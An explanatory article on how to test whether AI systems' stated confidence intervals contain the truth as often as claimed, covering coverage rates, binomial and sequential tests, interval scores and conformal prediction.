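# Testing whether AI systems' stated confidence intervals contain the truth as often as claimed

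## What an AI system claims when it states an interval

Many AI systems that predict a quantity give a best guess and a range labeled with a percentage. The percentage is a claim about how often such ranges contain the true value, so about nine in ten of the ranges a system labels 90% should contain it. Forecasters and statisticians have long used such ranges, and researchers now ask whether those produced by neural networks and language models contain the truth as often as their labels imply.

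In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, for the population of Montréal in 2027. It gave a point forecast of about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area, with a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. The model attached no percentage to this range, so no later figure could count for or against it, because a plausible range might contain the truth half the time or nearly always. For their test questions, the researchers therefore wrote a stricter prompt, which asks for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound at a set probability, usually 90%.

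Suppose GPT-5.1 had given the same two bounds in reply to that stricter prompt. The nominal level of the interval, meaning the rate at which such intervals should contain the truth, would be 90%. Its width would be 0.44 million people. Now suppose the 2027 figure comes in at 5.1 million. The interval has missed, but a 90% level allows one miss in ten, and this may be the one. A figure of 4.7 million would settle just as little, since intervals at a 50% level also contain the truth half the time. (A single miss refutes only a level of 100%.) To check the level, someone has to collect many intervals and count:

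coverage = (number of intervals that contain the true value) ÷ (number of intervals)

If only 70% of a large collection of 90% intervals contain the truth, the intervals show undercoverage, usually because they are too narrow.

Coverage alone is easy to obtain. Qin and Andriushchenko note that a model that always answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" covers every outcome. A model could reach 90% coverage by giving that answer nine times in ten and, the tenth time, a range so narrow that it almost certainly misses. Researchers therefore report width alongside coverage, or combine the two in a penalty called the interval score.

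### Three kinds of interval

A confidence interval estimates a fixed value in a population, such as the average effect of a drug on blood pressure. A different sample of patients would have produced an interval with different endpoints. A 90% confidence level means that, over repeated samples, the procedure produces intervals that contain the fixed value at least 90% of the time. Once an interval has been computed, it either contains the value or doesn't, so *Predictive Interval Models for Non-parametric Regression* (2014) puts the probability that it does at zero or one. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that even people with advanced statistical training misread confidence intervals as probability statements about the true value.

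A 90% Bayesian credible interval has a 90% probability of containing the unknown value. It would be a mistake to read a confidence interval this way. To get a credible interval, the analyst starts with a prior probability distribution for the unknown value, updates it on the data, and takes an interval that holds 90% of the updated distribution. The result depends on the prior and the model. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that credible intervals do not in general guarantee coverage over repeated samples, and that such guarantees typically hold only in the limit of large amounts of data.

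A prediction interval is a range for one new outcome, such as the next patient's drop in blood pressure. It has to allow for differences between patients as well as uncertainty about the average. Suppose the drop is normally distributed across patients, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 90% confidence interval for the average drop extends about 1.6 points either side of the estimate with 100 patients, and about 0.8 with 400. The 90% prediction interval for the next patient extends about 16.5 points either side in both cases. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) makes the same point about forecasts of reoffending, where quadrupling the sample roughly halves a confidence interval but leaves a prediction interval almost as wide. *bartMachine* (2013), a machine-learning package, computes credible intervals for the average outcome at given inputs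 and wider prediction intervals for a single outcome. A user who mistakes the credible intervals for prediction intervals will find that outcomes fall outside them far more often than the stated level implies, even though the software is working correctly.

The intervals that language models write don't fit these categories well. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³) and requested a "confidence interval" between two powers of ten. They call the same interval a prediction interval in their method section, and acknowledge in an appendix that it is really a credible interval based on the model's subjective belief. The confusion is understandable, because the number of pennies is fixed, the estimate doesn't come from a sample of a population, and there is no future outcome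 to predict. Whatever a 90% interval is called, the claim can be tested over many questions, since nine in ten of the intervals should contain the answer.

Confusion about which quantity an interval should contain does more damage than confusion about what the interval is called. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had language models forecast the results of experiments from their registered plans. Each experiment has a true effect, which nobody observes, and a reported estimate, which differs from the true effect because of sampling error. Vivalt told the models to allow for both uncertainty about the true effect and sampling error, and scored their intervals against the reported estimates.

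Without that instruction, a fair test would have been difficult. For example, suppose a model's uncertainty about the true effect is as large as the study's sampling error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. An interval that contains the true effect 90% of the time will then contain the reported estimate only about 76% of the time. An interval wide enough to contain the estimate 90% of the time will contain the true effect about 98% of the time. A tester who checked each interval against the wrong target would judge the first overconfident and the second too cautious, though each has the right width for its intended target. The Montréal request has the same ambiguity, since official population figures are estimates.

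### Where the intervals come from

Some models are trained to output more than one number. A quantile model estimates, for given inputs, the values that the outcome falls below 5% and 95% of the time, and the range between them is a 90% interval. Other models output a whole probability distribution, from which a user can read the same two values. If the estimates were exact, the intervals would contain the outcome as often as claimed. In practice the estimates are imperfect, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) warn in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the intervals may then do so less often. Haußmann and colleagues raise a similar concern about Bayesian neural networks, which average over many possible settings of the network's internal weights. That average usually can't be computed exactly for a deep network, and the common approximations can produce intervals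 that contain the outcome too often or too rarely, however much data there is.

A language model can also write a range when a user asks for one, which is called a verbalized interval. The model generates the bounds by the same process as the rest of its answer, and the request supplies no record of its past errors from which to set the width. Epstein and colleagues describe two ways to get a range from a language model without relying on the bounds it writes. One is to ask the question many times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the answers. The other uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible whole-number answer, adding numbers to a set from most to least probable until their total probability passes 90%. Both methods measure how spread out the model's answers are, which may differ from how far they are from the truth.

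The third source is the model's errors on cases with known answers. The developer sets aside a group of these cases, called a calibration set, that played no part in training, runs the finished model on them and records how far off each prediction was. With 99 cases, the developer takes the 90th smallest error, then adds and subtracts that amount around every new prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat this procedure as the simplest case of conformal prediction, a family of methods with a proven coverage guarantee. It works with any kind of model, including a language model whose own ranges are too narrow, though the intervals will be wide if the model predicts poorly.

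### Four readings of "90% coverage"

Even when the target and the method are settled, "90% coverage" can mean at least four things. A hospital that uses a system to predict a 90% interval for each patient's recovery time could mean any of them.

The weakest claim an AI system can make with a 90% interval is marginal coverage, which means that its intervals contain the true recovery time for 90% of all the patients it will meet. Suppose 80% of patients are easy to predict and their intervals always contain the true recovery time, while the other 20% are hard to predict and their intervals contain it half the time. Average coverage is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, so the 90% label is accurate in this sense.

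A doctor with a hard case would want to know the 50% figure. Conditional coverage is coverage for a particular kind of case, or for each single case. In an example from *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), the intervals have poor coverage for all patients under 25, which a good average over all ages can hide. One can require coverage for narrower and narrower groups, down to patients who share every recorded characteristic, but the requirement gets harder to meet as the groups narrow.

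Coverage among future patients also depends on which past patients the hospital used for calibration, since a different batch would have produced intervals of different widths. The usual guarantee averages over all the batches that the hospital might have drawn. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction by Reweighting Nonconformity Score* (2023) objects that practitioners care about the rate they will get from the batch they have. *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2017) gives the example of a method whose intervals contain 100% of outcomes half the time and 90% the other half. It meets a 95% level on average, as does a method whose intervals always contain 95%. A hospital with one batch cannot tell whether its coverage is 100% or 90%. According to *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022), coverage with the simplest conformal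 method is very unlikely to fall far below the nominal level, provided the batch is reasonably large.

Finally, someone may mean how often the intervals contain the truth over a long run of time. If the hospital forecasts each day how many beds it will need, and its interval contains the actual number on 900 of 1,000 days, the rate is 90%. That rate is the same whether the 100 misses are scattered through the period or all fall in one epidemic, when the forecasts matter most.

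### Exchangeability

Applying a rate from past cases to new ones requires assuming that the cases are alike in some way. Most coverage guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. The new case's error is then equally likely to have any rank, from smallest to largest. In the recipe with 99 past errors, the new error therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest of the 100.

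Exchangeability holds if the hospital draws both the calibration cases and the case to predict at random from one year's patient records. Angelopoulos and colleagues list this kind of sampling without replacement as a standard example. Exchangeability doesn't require the cases to be independent or the model to be accurate.

If a model trained on data up to 2020 keeps predicting roughly the 2020 population of a growing city, its errors will increase every year, and an interval whose width is based on earlier errors will be too narrow. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases used for calibration and the cases the model is later applied to. The interval may not widen to reflect the shift. Haußmann and colleagues note that whether reported uncertainty increases under such a shift depends on the method, since most methods are calibrated only for new data that resemble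 the old.

Several kinds of evidence can support a claim of coverage. A mathematical proof applies wherever its assumptions hold, so the user has to judge whether exchangeability is plausible in the case at hand. Without a proof, someone has to count how often the intervals contain the truth. Questions with known answers make this quick, though the answers may have been in a language model's training data. Forecasts of future events avoid that problem but take longer to score. Researchers can also correct the intervals and count again on new cases, or deliberately change the data to see how much coverage remains. For a system already in use, the most direct evidence is a complete record of its past intervals and the outcomes.

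## How a claimed coverage rate is tested

To test a 90% claim, a tester first chooses the questions, prompt, and confidence level, and decides what will count as the true value and how low the measured coverage rate must be to refute the claim. The tester then collects one interval per question, counts how many contain the true value, and works out how far luck alone could have moved the count.

Choices made after seeing the results can hide a shortfall in coverage. Suppose a system's 90% intervals actually contain the truth 85% of the time, and a tester tries five wordings of the prompt on 100 fresh questions each. Even if the wording makes no difference, the best of the five hit rates will average about 89%, so reporting only that one will make the 90% claim look nearly right. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) measured the effect of a similar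 choice. GPT-5.6 Luna proposed ways of analyzing experiments, and the researchers computed 2,000 confidence intervals at a 95% level for the effects. The intervals contained the effect 94.9% of the time when the researchers fixed each analysis before looking at the data it applied to, but 92.0% of the time when they kept whichever analysis looked most significant on the same data.

### From a hit count to a verdict

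If a system's true coverage is p and the n questions are independent, the hit rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When true coverage is 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points for 100 questions and about 0.95 for 1,000.

An exact binomial interval, also known as a Clopper–Pearson interval, turns the count into a range of coverage rates that the data don't rule out. At 95% confidence, it leaves out every rate at which a count so low, or so high, would have had less than a 2.5% chance. With 83 hits out of 100, the interval runs from 74.2% to 89.8%, so the tester can reject the 90% claim. With 84 hits it runs from 75.3% to 90.6%, and the claim survives, though a true rate of 80% would fit the data too. (The 95% describes the tester's own interval and has nothing to do with the system's 90%.)

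The textbook approximate 95% interval for a hit rate, the rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, works badly for high rates and small samples. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated it at rates typical of good text classifiers. With fewer than 50 cases, the interval often contained the true rate less than 90% of the time, and in some settings about 60%. The exact interval's coverage never fell below 95%. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, had coverage close to 95% and was slightly narrower.

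A hundred questions are too few to catch a moderate failure. A system with 85% coverage would score 83 or lower only about a third of the time. Suppose the tester wants an 80% chance of catching such a system, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly failing one with exactly 90% coverage. The usual approximation for a one-sided test gives

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 250

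where 1.645 comes from the 5% and 0.842 from the 80%. Telling 88% from 90% takes about 1,470 questions, because the number grows with the inverse square of the gap.

Bank regulators have run an audit of this kind since the 1990s. A bank uses a value-at-risk model to estimate a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of trading days, which is a 99% interval with one open end. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) describes the US rules. Up to four misses, or days when the loss exceeds the estimate, in 250 days put the model in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, and ten or more in a red zone, where the multiplier that sets the bank's required capital rises from three to four. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) still publishes zones for 250 observations and calls amber (yellow) results questionable but not conclusive. That caution is reasonable because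 an accurate model has exactly five misses in 6.7% of samples, according to the binomial table in BIS (2020). By the same arithmetic, a model with 98% coverage, which misses twice as often as it should, falls in the green zone about 44% of the time.

These tests all assume that the claimed coverage is right unless there are too many misses. An overseer may instead want the developer to show that coverage is at least 99%. If true coverage were 99%, the chance of n hits in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds that ruling out a 1% rate of harmful outputs also takes 299 trials without a failure. A single miss raises the requirement to 473 questions. Even a system with 99.9% coverage would fail the 299-question test about a quarter of the time, because it would miss at least once. For a 90% level,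 29 hits without a miss are enough.

### Questions that share a source

Vivalt's test of forecasts of economic experiments, for example, has 1,459 questions, but they come from only 36 papers. A model that misjudges the setting of one experiment will probably miss on several of its outcomes at once, so the questions carry less information than their number suggests. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

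design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between hits within a source. Vivalt's papers supply about 40.5 questions each. If ρ were 0.2, an assumed rather than measured value, the design effect would be about 8.9, and the 1,459 questions would carry as much information as roughly 160 independent ones. Vivalt asked for 80% intervals. If true coverage were also 80%, the standard error would rise from 1.0 to about 3.1 percentage points. More questions about the same papers would add little information, because with 36 sources and this correlation the effective number of questions cannot exceed 36 ÷ 0.2 = 180.

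A correlation of that size is plausible for language models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers therefore carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. The study looked at names, not intervals, so anyone testing intervals would still have to estimate ρ from the hits.

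*The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) explains that sources of unequal size lower the effective number of questions further when hits are positively correlated, because a large source contributes many related pairs. In the example, the effective number would fall from about 160 to about 86 if the number of questions per paper had a standard deviation equal to its mean. The correlation also depends on the level being tested. In a collection of documents, Noonan found that 1,000 rows carried as much information as about 217 independent rows for estimating a median, but 621 for a 95th percentile. A set of questions may therefore test a 95% level more precisely than its results at 50% would suggest.

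With few sources, the design effect is uncertain, so the tester has to widen the interval further. Anglin simulated 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts. A 95% interval based on the effective sample size alone contained the true rate 93.0% of the time, and a further correction for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%. Vivalt gives each paper equal weight so that papers with many questions don't dominate. The result is the average coverage per paper, which can differ from coverage over all questions.

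Intervals calculated from repeated runs of the same questions can also be the wrong width. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites a test of repeated code-writing runs in which the ordinary binomial interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new problems. Models solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never, so results change little when the same set is rerun, but a new set could be much easier or harder. Claims about coverage usually concern new questions, so a tester gains more from adding questions than from repeating runs. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend statistical models that estimate the difficulty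 of each item and separate the sources of variation.

### Faulty answer keys and missing intervals

Errors in the answer key usually lower a system's measured coverage. Suppose 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, perhaps because someone mixed up thousands and millions, and the system's intervals never contain these wrong values. A system with a true coverage of exactly 90% will then have a measured coverage of 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%. With 1,000 questions, this looks like clear undercoverage, and adding more questions would make that wrong conclusion look more certain. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) recommends that a coverage study specify whether its benchmark is a known truth, a value for a finite population, or an estimate with its own sampling error.

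Vivalt had to match each question, written from a study's plan, to a number in the finished paper. The matching procedure scored each pair from 0 to 100, dropped pairs below 60, and hid the forecasts from reviewers so that nobody could discard a result because the model had missed it. After screening, only 1,459 of the 14,103 drafted questions reached the main analysis. Vivalt acknowledges that imperfect matches could add noise and that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast.

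A system can also shrink the sample by declining to answer. If it gives intervals for 800 of 1,000 questions and 720 of them contain the true value, coverage is 90% on the answered questions. If half of its intervals for the other 200 would have contained the true value, coverage over all the questions would be 82%. Without any assumption about the missing intervals, that figure could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. The 90% may still be useful to someone who sees only the answered cases, provided the system declines the same sorts of questions in use as in the test. A tester should therefore report the share of questions answered and decide in advance how to treat refusals and malformed ranges.

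*CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that analyze data, computes coverage only over suitable tasks where the agent returned a valid interval. Each run has at most seven such tasks on the realistic exam and 34 on the hard one. Even if all seven intervals contained the truth, the exact 95% confidence interval for the coverage rate would run from 59% to 100%.

### Scoring width and misses together

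Very wide intervals can give a system a high hit rate and still be of no use to anyone. The interval score removes the advantage by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval from l to u, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × the distance by which the truth lies outside

where α is the share of misses that the level allows. At a 90% level α is 0.1, so each unit of distance costs 20. If the truth is 65, the interval [40, 60] scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120, while [30, 70] scores 40. Lower is better, so the wider interval wins. Had the truth been 55, both would have hit and the narrower one would have won, by 20 to 40.

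The factor 2/α gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. For a 90% interval, raising the upper bound by one unit adds 1 to the score for the extra width, but subtracts 20 if the truth lies well above the bound. Raising the bound therefore improves the expected score as long as the forecaster thinks the truth has more than a 5% chance of lying above it. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so forecasters get the best expected score by leaving a 5% chance on each side. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

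A forecaster can get a good interval score even when its claimed coverage rate is wrong. Suppose one forecaster's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its "90%" intervals contain the truth only 80% of the time. Its average score is about 4.5. A second forecaster, whose errors are three times as large, gives intervals with exactly 90% coverage and gets a worse score of about 12.4. The first forecaster is more useful to most people even though its intervals are mislabeled, so a tester needs both the hit rate and the score.

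The score is also in the units of the quantity, so in a mixed set of questions, those about national populations would count far more than those about interest rates. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the bounds and the truth before scoring. In the example, [40, 60] then scores about 2.0 and [30, 70] about 0.85, and the scores would be the same if every number were a million times larger. Logarithms require positive values, so the method doesn't work for quantities that can be negative, such as temperature changes or profits.

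Some systems output a whole probability distribution, and testers can score it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It can be written as

CRPS = (average distance from the forecast to the truth) − ½ × (average distance between two independent draws from the forecast)

If a forecast puts equal probability on 40 and 60 and the truth is 65, the average distance to the truth is 15 and the average distance between two draws from the forecast is 10. The CRPS is 15 minus half of 10, or 10. A forecast of exactly 50 has no spread, so its CRPS is its error, 15. The CRPS amounts to a weighted average of interval scores at every level, so it is a good overall measure of a forecast but a poor check on any one level. A tester who has only a 90% interval can't compute the CRPS without assuming a shape for the rest of the distribution.

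### Failures that an average hides

Coverage can be correct on average but poor for some groups, such as the hard-to-predict patients in the hospital example. Testers can look for such groups by counting hits separately, for example by subject, by the size of the quantity or by the width of the interval. But if they check 20 independent groups at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail by luck, so it is better to choose the groups beforehand and use a stricter threshold for each.

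Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues review ways to summarize such failures in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2026). The most common measure, the coverage gap, is the average absolute difference between each group's hit rate and the claimed rate. It needs many cases per group. With 20 cases in each, the expected gap is about 5 percentage points even when every group's true coverage matches a claimed 90%. Another measure searches for the slice of the data with the worst coverage, where a slice is all the cases whose weighted sum of inputs falls within a given range. With little data, this measure exaggerates failures, because a search over many slices will find one with low coverage by chance.

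They propose training a second model, a classifier, to predict from the inputs whether each interval will contain the true value. If coverage is 90% for every kind of case, no classifier can do better in the long run than always predicting a 90% chance. One that does better has identified cases where coverage differs from 90%.

The procedure splits the test cases into several parts, trains the classifier on all but one, and scores its predictions on the part left out, repeating until every part has been left out once. At the hospital, coverage was 100% for the easy 80% of patients and 50% for the rest. Always predicting 90% gives an average squared error of 0.09. A classifier that recognizes the two groups predicts 100% for one and 50% for the other, which lowers the error to 0.05. The difference, 0.04, equals the average squared gap between each patient's coverage and 90%.

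A weaker classifier would find a smaller gap, so apart from sampling noise, the method understates the gap. A result near zero may mean that coverage is even across cases, that the classifier missed the unevenness, or that the inputs don't reveal it. No method can guarantee exact coverage for every case without further assumptions, so the size of the gap usually matters more than whether one exists.

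### Misses that come in runs

When forecasts are made in sequence, the order of the misses is informative. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most of the literature tested only the overall hit rate, even where the size of errors clearly changed over time. In such cases, intervals of constant width will be too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones, but the overall hit rate can still match the claimed rate.

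Christoffersen's test checks whether the overall rate is correct and whether a miss today changes the chance of a miss tomorrow. Suppose that among 1,000 pairs of consecutive days, 100 begin with a miss and 900 with a hit. A miss follows in 30 of the 100 and in 70 of the 900. That makes 100 misses in total, as expected at a 90% level, but the chance of a miss is 30% after a miss and about 8% after a hit. The test compares how probable the data are under these two separate rates and under a single rate of 10%. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is about 36, far above the 5.99 that the joint test requires to reject the claimed coverage at the 5% significance level.

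The test compares only neighboring days, so it could fail to detect misses that recur every Monday. It can also give false alarms when forecast horizons overlap. If a system forecasts each day the total sales over the next seven days, one unexpected event affects several outcomes, and misses will cluster even when each interval has the right coverage.

These tests are weak when misses are rare. Lopez simulated returns whose volatility changed over time and tested several faulty models of the 1% loss limit. One set its limit from the worst 1% of the past 500 returns. The binomial test rejected it in 23.2% of simulations and Christoffersen's test in 33.1%. For a model that assumed constant volatility, the figures were 52.3% and 56.3%. Christoffersen's test rejected these models more often because it also considers the order of misses, but a faulty model could often pass both tests.

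### Tests that can be read at any time

People overseeing a system in use will want to check its record as it grows. Ordinary tests aren't valid when used this way, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. If the overseers run a two-sided 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, they will wrongly reject a system whose intervals have the claimed coverage about 19% of the time.

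Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, use e-values to avoid the problem. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the system is calibrated, so a large one is evidence against calibration. It is like the winnings from a fair bet. To test a 90% level, start with 1 and bet that the system misses 20% of the time. After each miss, multiply by 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2, and after each hit by 0.8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.89. If the chance of a miss is 10% every time, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, so the bet makes no profit on average. The chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the product after every question and reject the claim as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the life of the system.

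The number of questions the test needs depends on the bet. If the system misses 20% of the time, a bet on 20% takes about 70 questions to bring the product to 20. If it misses 15% of the time, the same bet needs nearly 800 questions, while a bet on 15% needs about 245. The tester can adjust the bet as results come in, provided each bet is set before the next outcome arrives. In simulations by Arnold and colleagues, e-values detected miscalibration about as well as existing methods that don't allow early looks at the results.

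Forecasts several steps ahead need an adjustment, because the tester must place new bets before learning how earlier ones turned out. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes two adjustments, one to the stopping rule and one to the e-values. For forecasts k steps ahead, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) multiplies the threshold by 2.718 times the natural logarithm of k. For daily forecasts made a week ahead, this raises a threshold of 20 to about 106. An alarm doesn't identify what went wrong, but a plot of the e-values over time can show which periods to examine.

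## A mathematical guarantee: conformal prediction

A developer can also use conformal prediction to build intervals whose coverage follows from a proof, without first scoring thousands of forecasts. The most common version, split conformal prediction, splits the available data into one part for training and another for calibration.

### The recipe

Suppose the developer wants a nominal level of 1 − α, where α is the allowed share of misses. The procedure has four steps.

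1. Train the model on one part of the data and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Run it on the n cases of the calibration set and compute a nonconformity score for each, which is a number that grows as the true value fits the prediction worse. The simplest score is the size of the error.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this score q.
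4. For each new case, report the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

For example, suppose a hospital wants 90% intervals for recovery times and has 20 calibration patients. The model predicted 8 days for one of them, who took 9.1, so that patient's score is 1.1. In order, the 20 scores are

0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 2.8, 3.1, 3.5, 4.2, 6.0

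Since 0.9 × 21 = 18.9, the rank k is 19 and q is 4.2 days. If the model predicts 11 days for a new patient, the interval runs from 6.8 to 15.2 days.

The recipe multiplies by n + 1 because the proof relies on ranking the new patient's score together with the other 20. Multiplying by n would select the 18th score, 3.5, since 18 is 90% of 20, and the resulting intervals would have an average coverage of only 18/21, or 85.7%.

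### Why the guarantee holds

The 20 calibration scores and the new patient's score, which the hospital doesn't know yet, make 21 scores in total. If the patients are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 21. The interval contains the new patient's recovery time exactly when the new score is no larger than q, the 19th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when the new score is among the 19 smallest of the 21, which has a probability of 19/21, or about 90.5%.

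The same argument for any n gives a coverage of k/(n + 1). Because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, it is at least that number and exceeds it by less than 1. Therefore

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 20 calibration cases and a 90% level, these bounds are 90% and 94.8%. With 999 cases they are 90% and 90.1%, so the intervals are hardly more cautious than necessary. The lower bound comes from the inventors of the method. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues added the upper bound in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016).

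The lower bound still holds when some scores are equal, but the upper bound can fail. If a model predicts a whole number and is exactly right 95% of the time, q will usually be zero, and the zero-width intervals will then have 95% coverage. Breaking ties at random restores the upper bound.

The proof uses only the order of the scores, so the errors can follow any distribution, and the result holds for 20 calibration cases as well as for 20,000. The result depends on exchangeability, so it may not hold under distribution shift.

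The calibration cases must also play no part in building the model. A model usually fits its own training cases better than new ones, and Lei and colleagues warn that intervals based on training errors can contain the truth far less often than claimed. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the guarantee also breaks, more subtly, if a developer compares two models on the calibration set, keeps the one with the smaller errors, and then calibrates it on the same cases. The chosen model's errors on those cases are small partly by luck, so its errors on new cases will tend to be larger. Choosing the model on separate data avoids this problem.

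### What a bad model costs

The guarantee doesn't require a good model, but a bad one produces wide intervals. Suppose recovery times are spread evenly between 0 and 40 days, and a model predicts 20 days for everyone. Its errors are spread evenly between 0 and 20 days, so with a large calibration set its 90% interval runs from about 2 to 38 days. A second model has errors spread evenly between 0 and 2 days, so its intervals extend about 1.8 days either side of the prediction. Both models' intervals have 90% coverage, but only the second model's are narrow enough to help a hospital plan its beds.

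The choice of score matters too. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, consider scores that are random noise. The method then returns a random selection of the possible answers, just large enough to contain the truth at the stated rate. An accurate 90% label is therefore not evidence that the underlying model is good.

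### Origins, and the version without a split

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, it grew out of Vovk's work as a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, who wanted to define randomness for finite sequences. In a long string of 0s with a single 1, a very short computer program can pick out the 1, but a program that picks out a particular 0 has to state its position. The 1 is atypical in this sense, and the idea of measuring how atypical an item is later became the nonconformity score. Statisticians had studied a closely related idea, the tolerance region, since the 1940s. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in 2003, while writing a book on the subject with Vovk.

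The original method, now known as full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration. To decide whether a recovery time of 12 days belongs in the interval, the developer adds the new patient to the data as if 12 were the true value, retrains the model on everything, and computes the error for every patient. The interval includes 12 unless the new patient's error is unusually large compared with the others. The developer repeats this for every other candidate value. This can take thousands of training runs per prediction, which is infeasible for a large neural network.

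Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version in 2002. It needs only one training run, but the model learns from fewer cases, often half of those available. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) points out that the model will probably be less accurate as a result, which tends to widen the intervals. This problem doesn't arise when the developer collects new cases only to calibrate an existing model, as a hospital might do with a system it has bought.

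### The smallest usable calibration set

The recipe breaks down when k is larger than n, because there is no score with that rank. To avoid this, (1 − α)(n + 1) must be at most n, which means

n ≥ (1 − α)/α

The minimum is 9 cases for a 90% level, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. A 99.9% level takes 999.

With eight cases and a 90% level, for example, k is 9. Lei and colleagues then set q to infinity, so every interval covers the whole number line. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the intervals are useless. No better answer is possible without further assumptions. The new error has a one in nine chance of being larger than all eight calibration errors, and the data don't limit how much larger it could be.

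If a developer used the largest of n calibration errors instead, average coverage would be n/(n + 1). With eight cases, that is 88.9%, which is only slightly too low. The shortfall is more serious at higher confidence levels. With 20 cases and a 99% level, coverage would be 95.2%, so the intervals would miss nearly five times as often as claimed.

Calibration sets at or just above the minimum size work, but the largest error determines the width of every interval. In the hospital example, raising the level from 90% to 95% changes k from 19 to 20, and one patient's error raises q from 4.2 to 6.0 days.

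### Coverage with one calibration set

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but a hospital uses only one. If the patients in that set happened to be easy to predict, q will be too small for as long as the hospital uses that set.

It is possible to work out how much coverage varies from one set to another. Replace each calibration score by the share of all patients who would have a smaller score. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, these shares behave like n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage that the hospital will get in the long run is the kth smallest of them, and the kth smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), in agreement with the proof above, and its standard deviation is approximately

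√(α(1 − α)/(n + 2))

Angelopoulos and Bates trace the result to Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). For a 90% level, the result gives the following figures.

| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of a poor set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 9.0 points | 13% chance of coverage below 80% |
| 99 | 90% | 3.0 points | 6% chance of coverage below 85% |
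| 1,000 | 90% | 0.9 points | 2% chance of coverage below 88% |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases for most purposes. By their calculation, to have a 90% chance of being within 5 percentage points of a 90% level, a developer needs 102 cases. For the same chance of being within 1 point, the developer needs 2,491, and for a tenth of a point, 244,390.

This variation matters when auditing a conformal system. Suppose a developer calibrates on 1,000 cases and a tester scores the intervals on another 1,000. If the tester wants to know whether the developer followed the recipe correctly, the hit rate has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, because both sets of cases vary. If the tester wants to estimate how often this particular system's intervals will contain the truth, the calibration set is fixed and only the test cases vary, so the standard deviation is 0.95 points.

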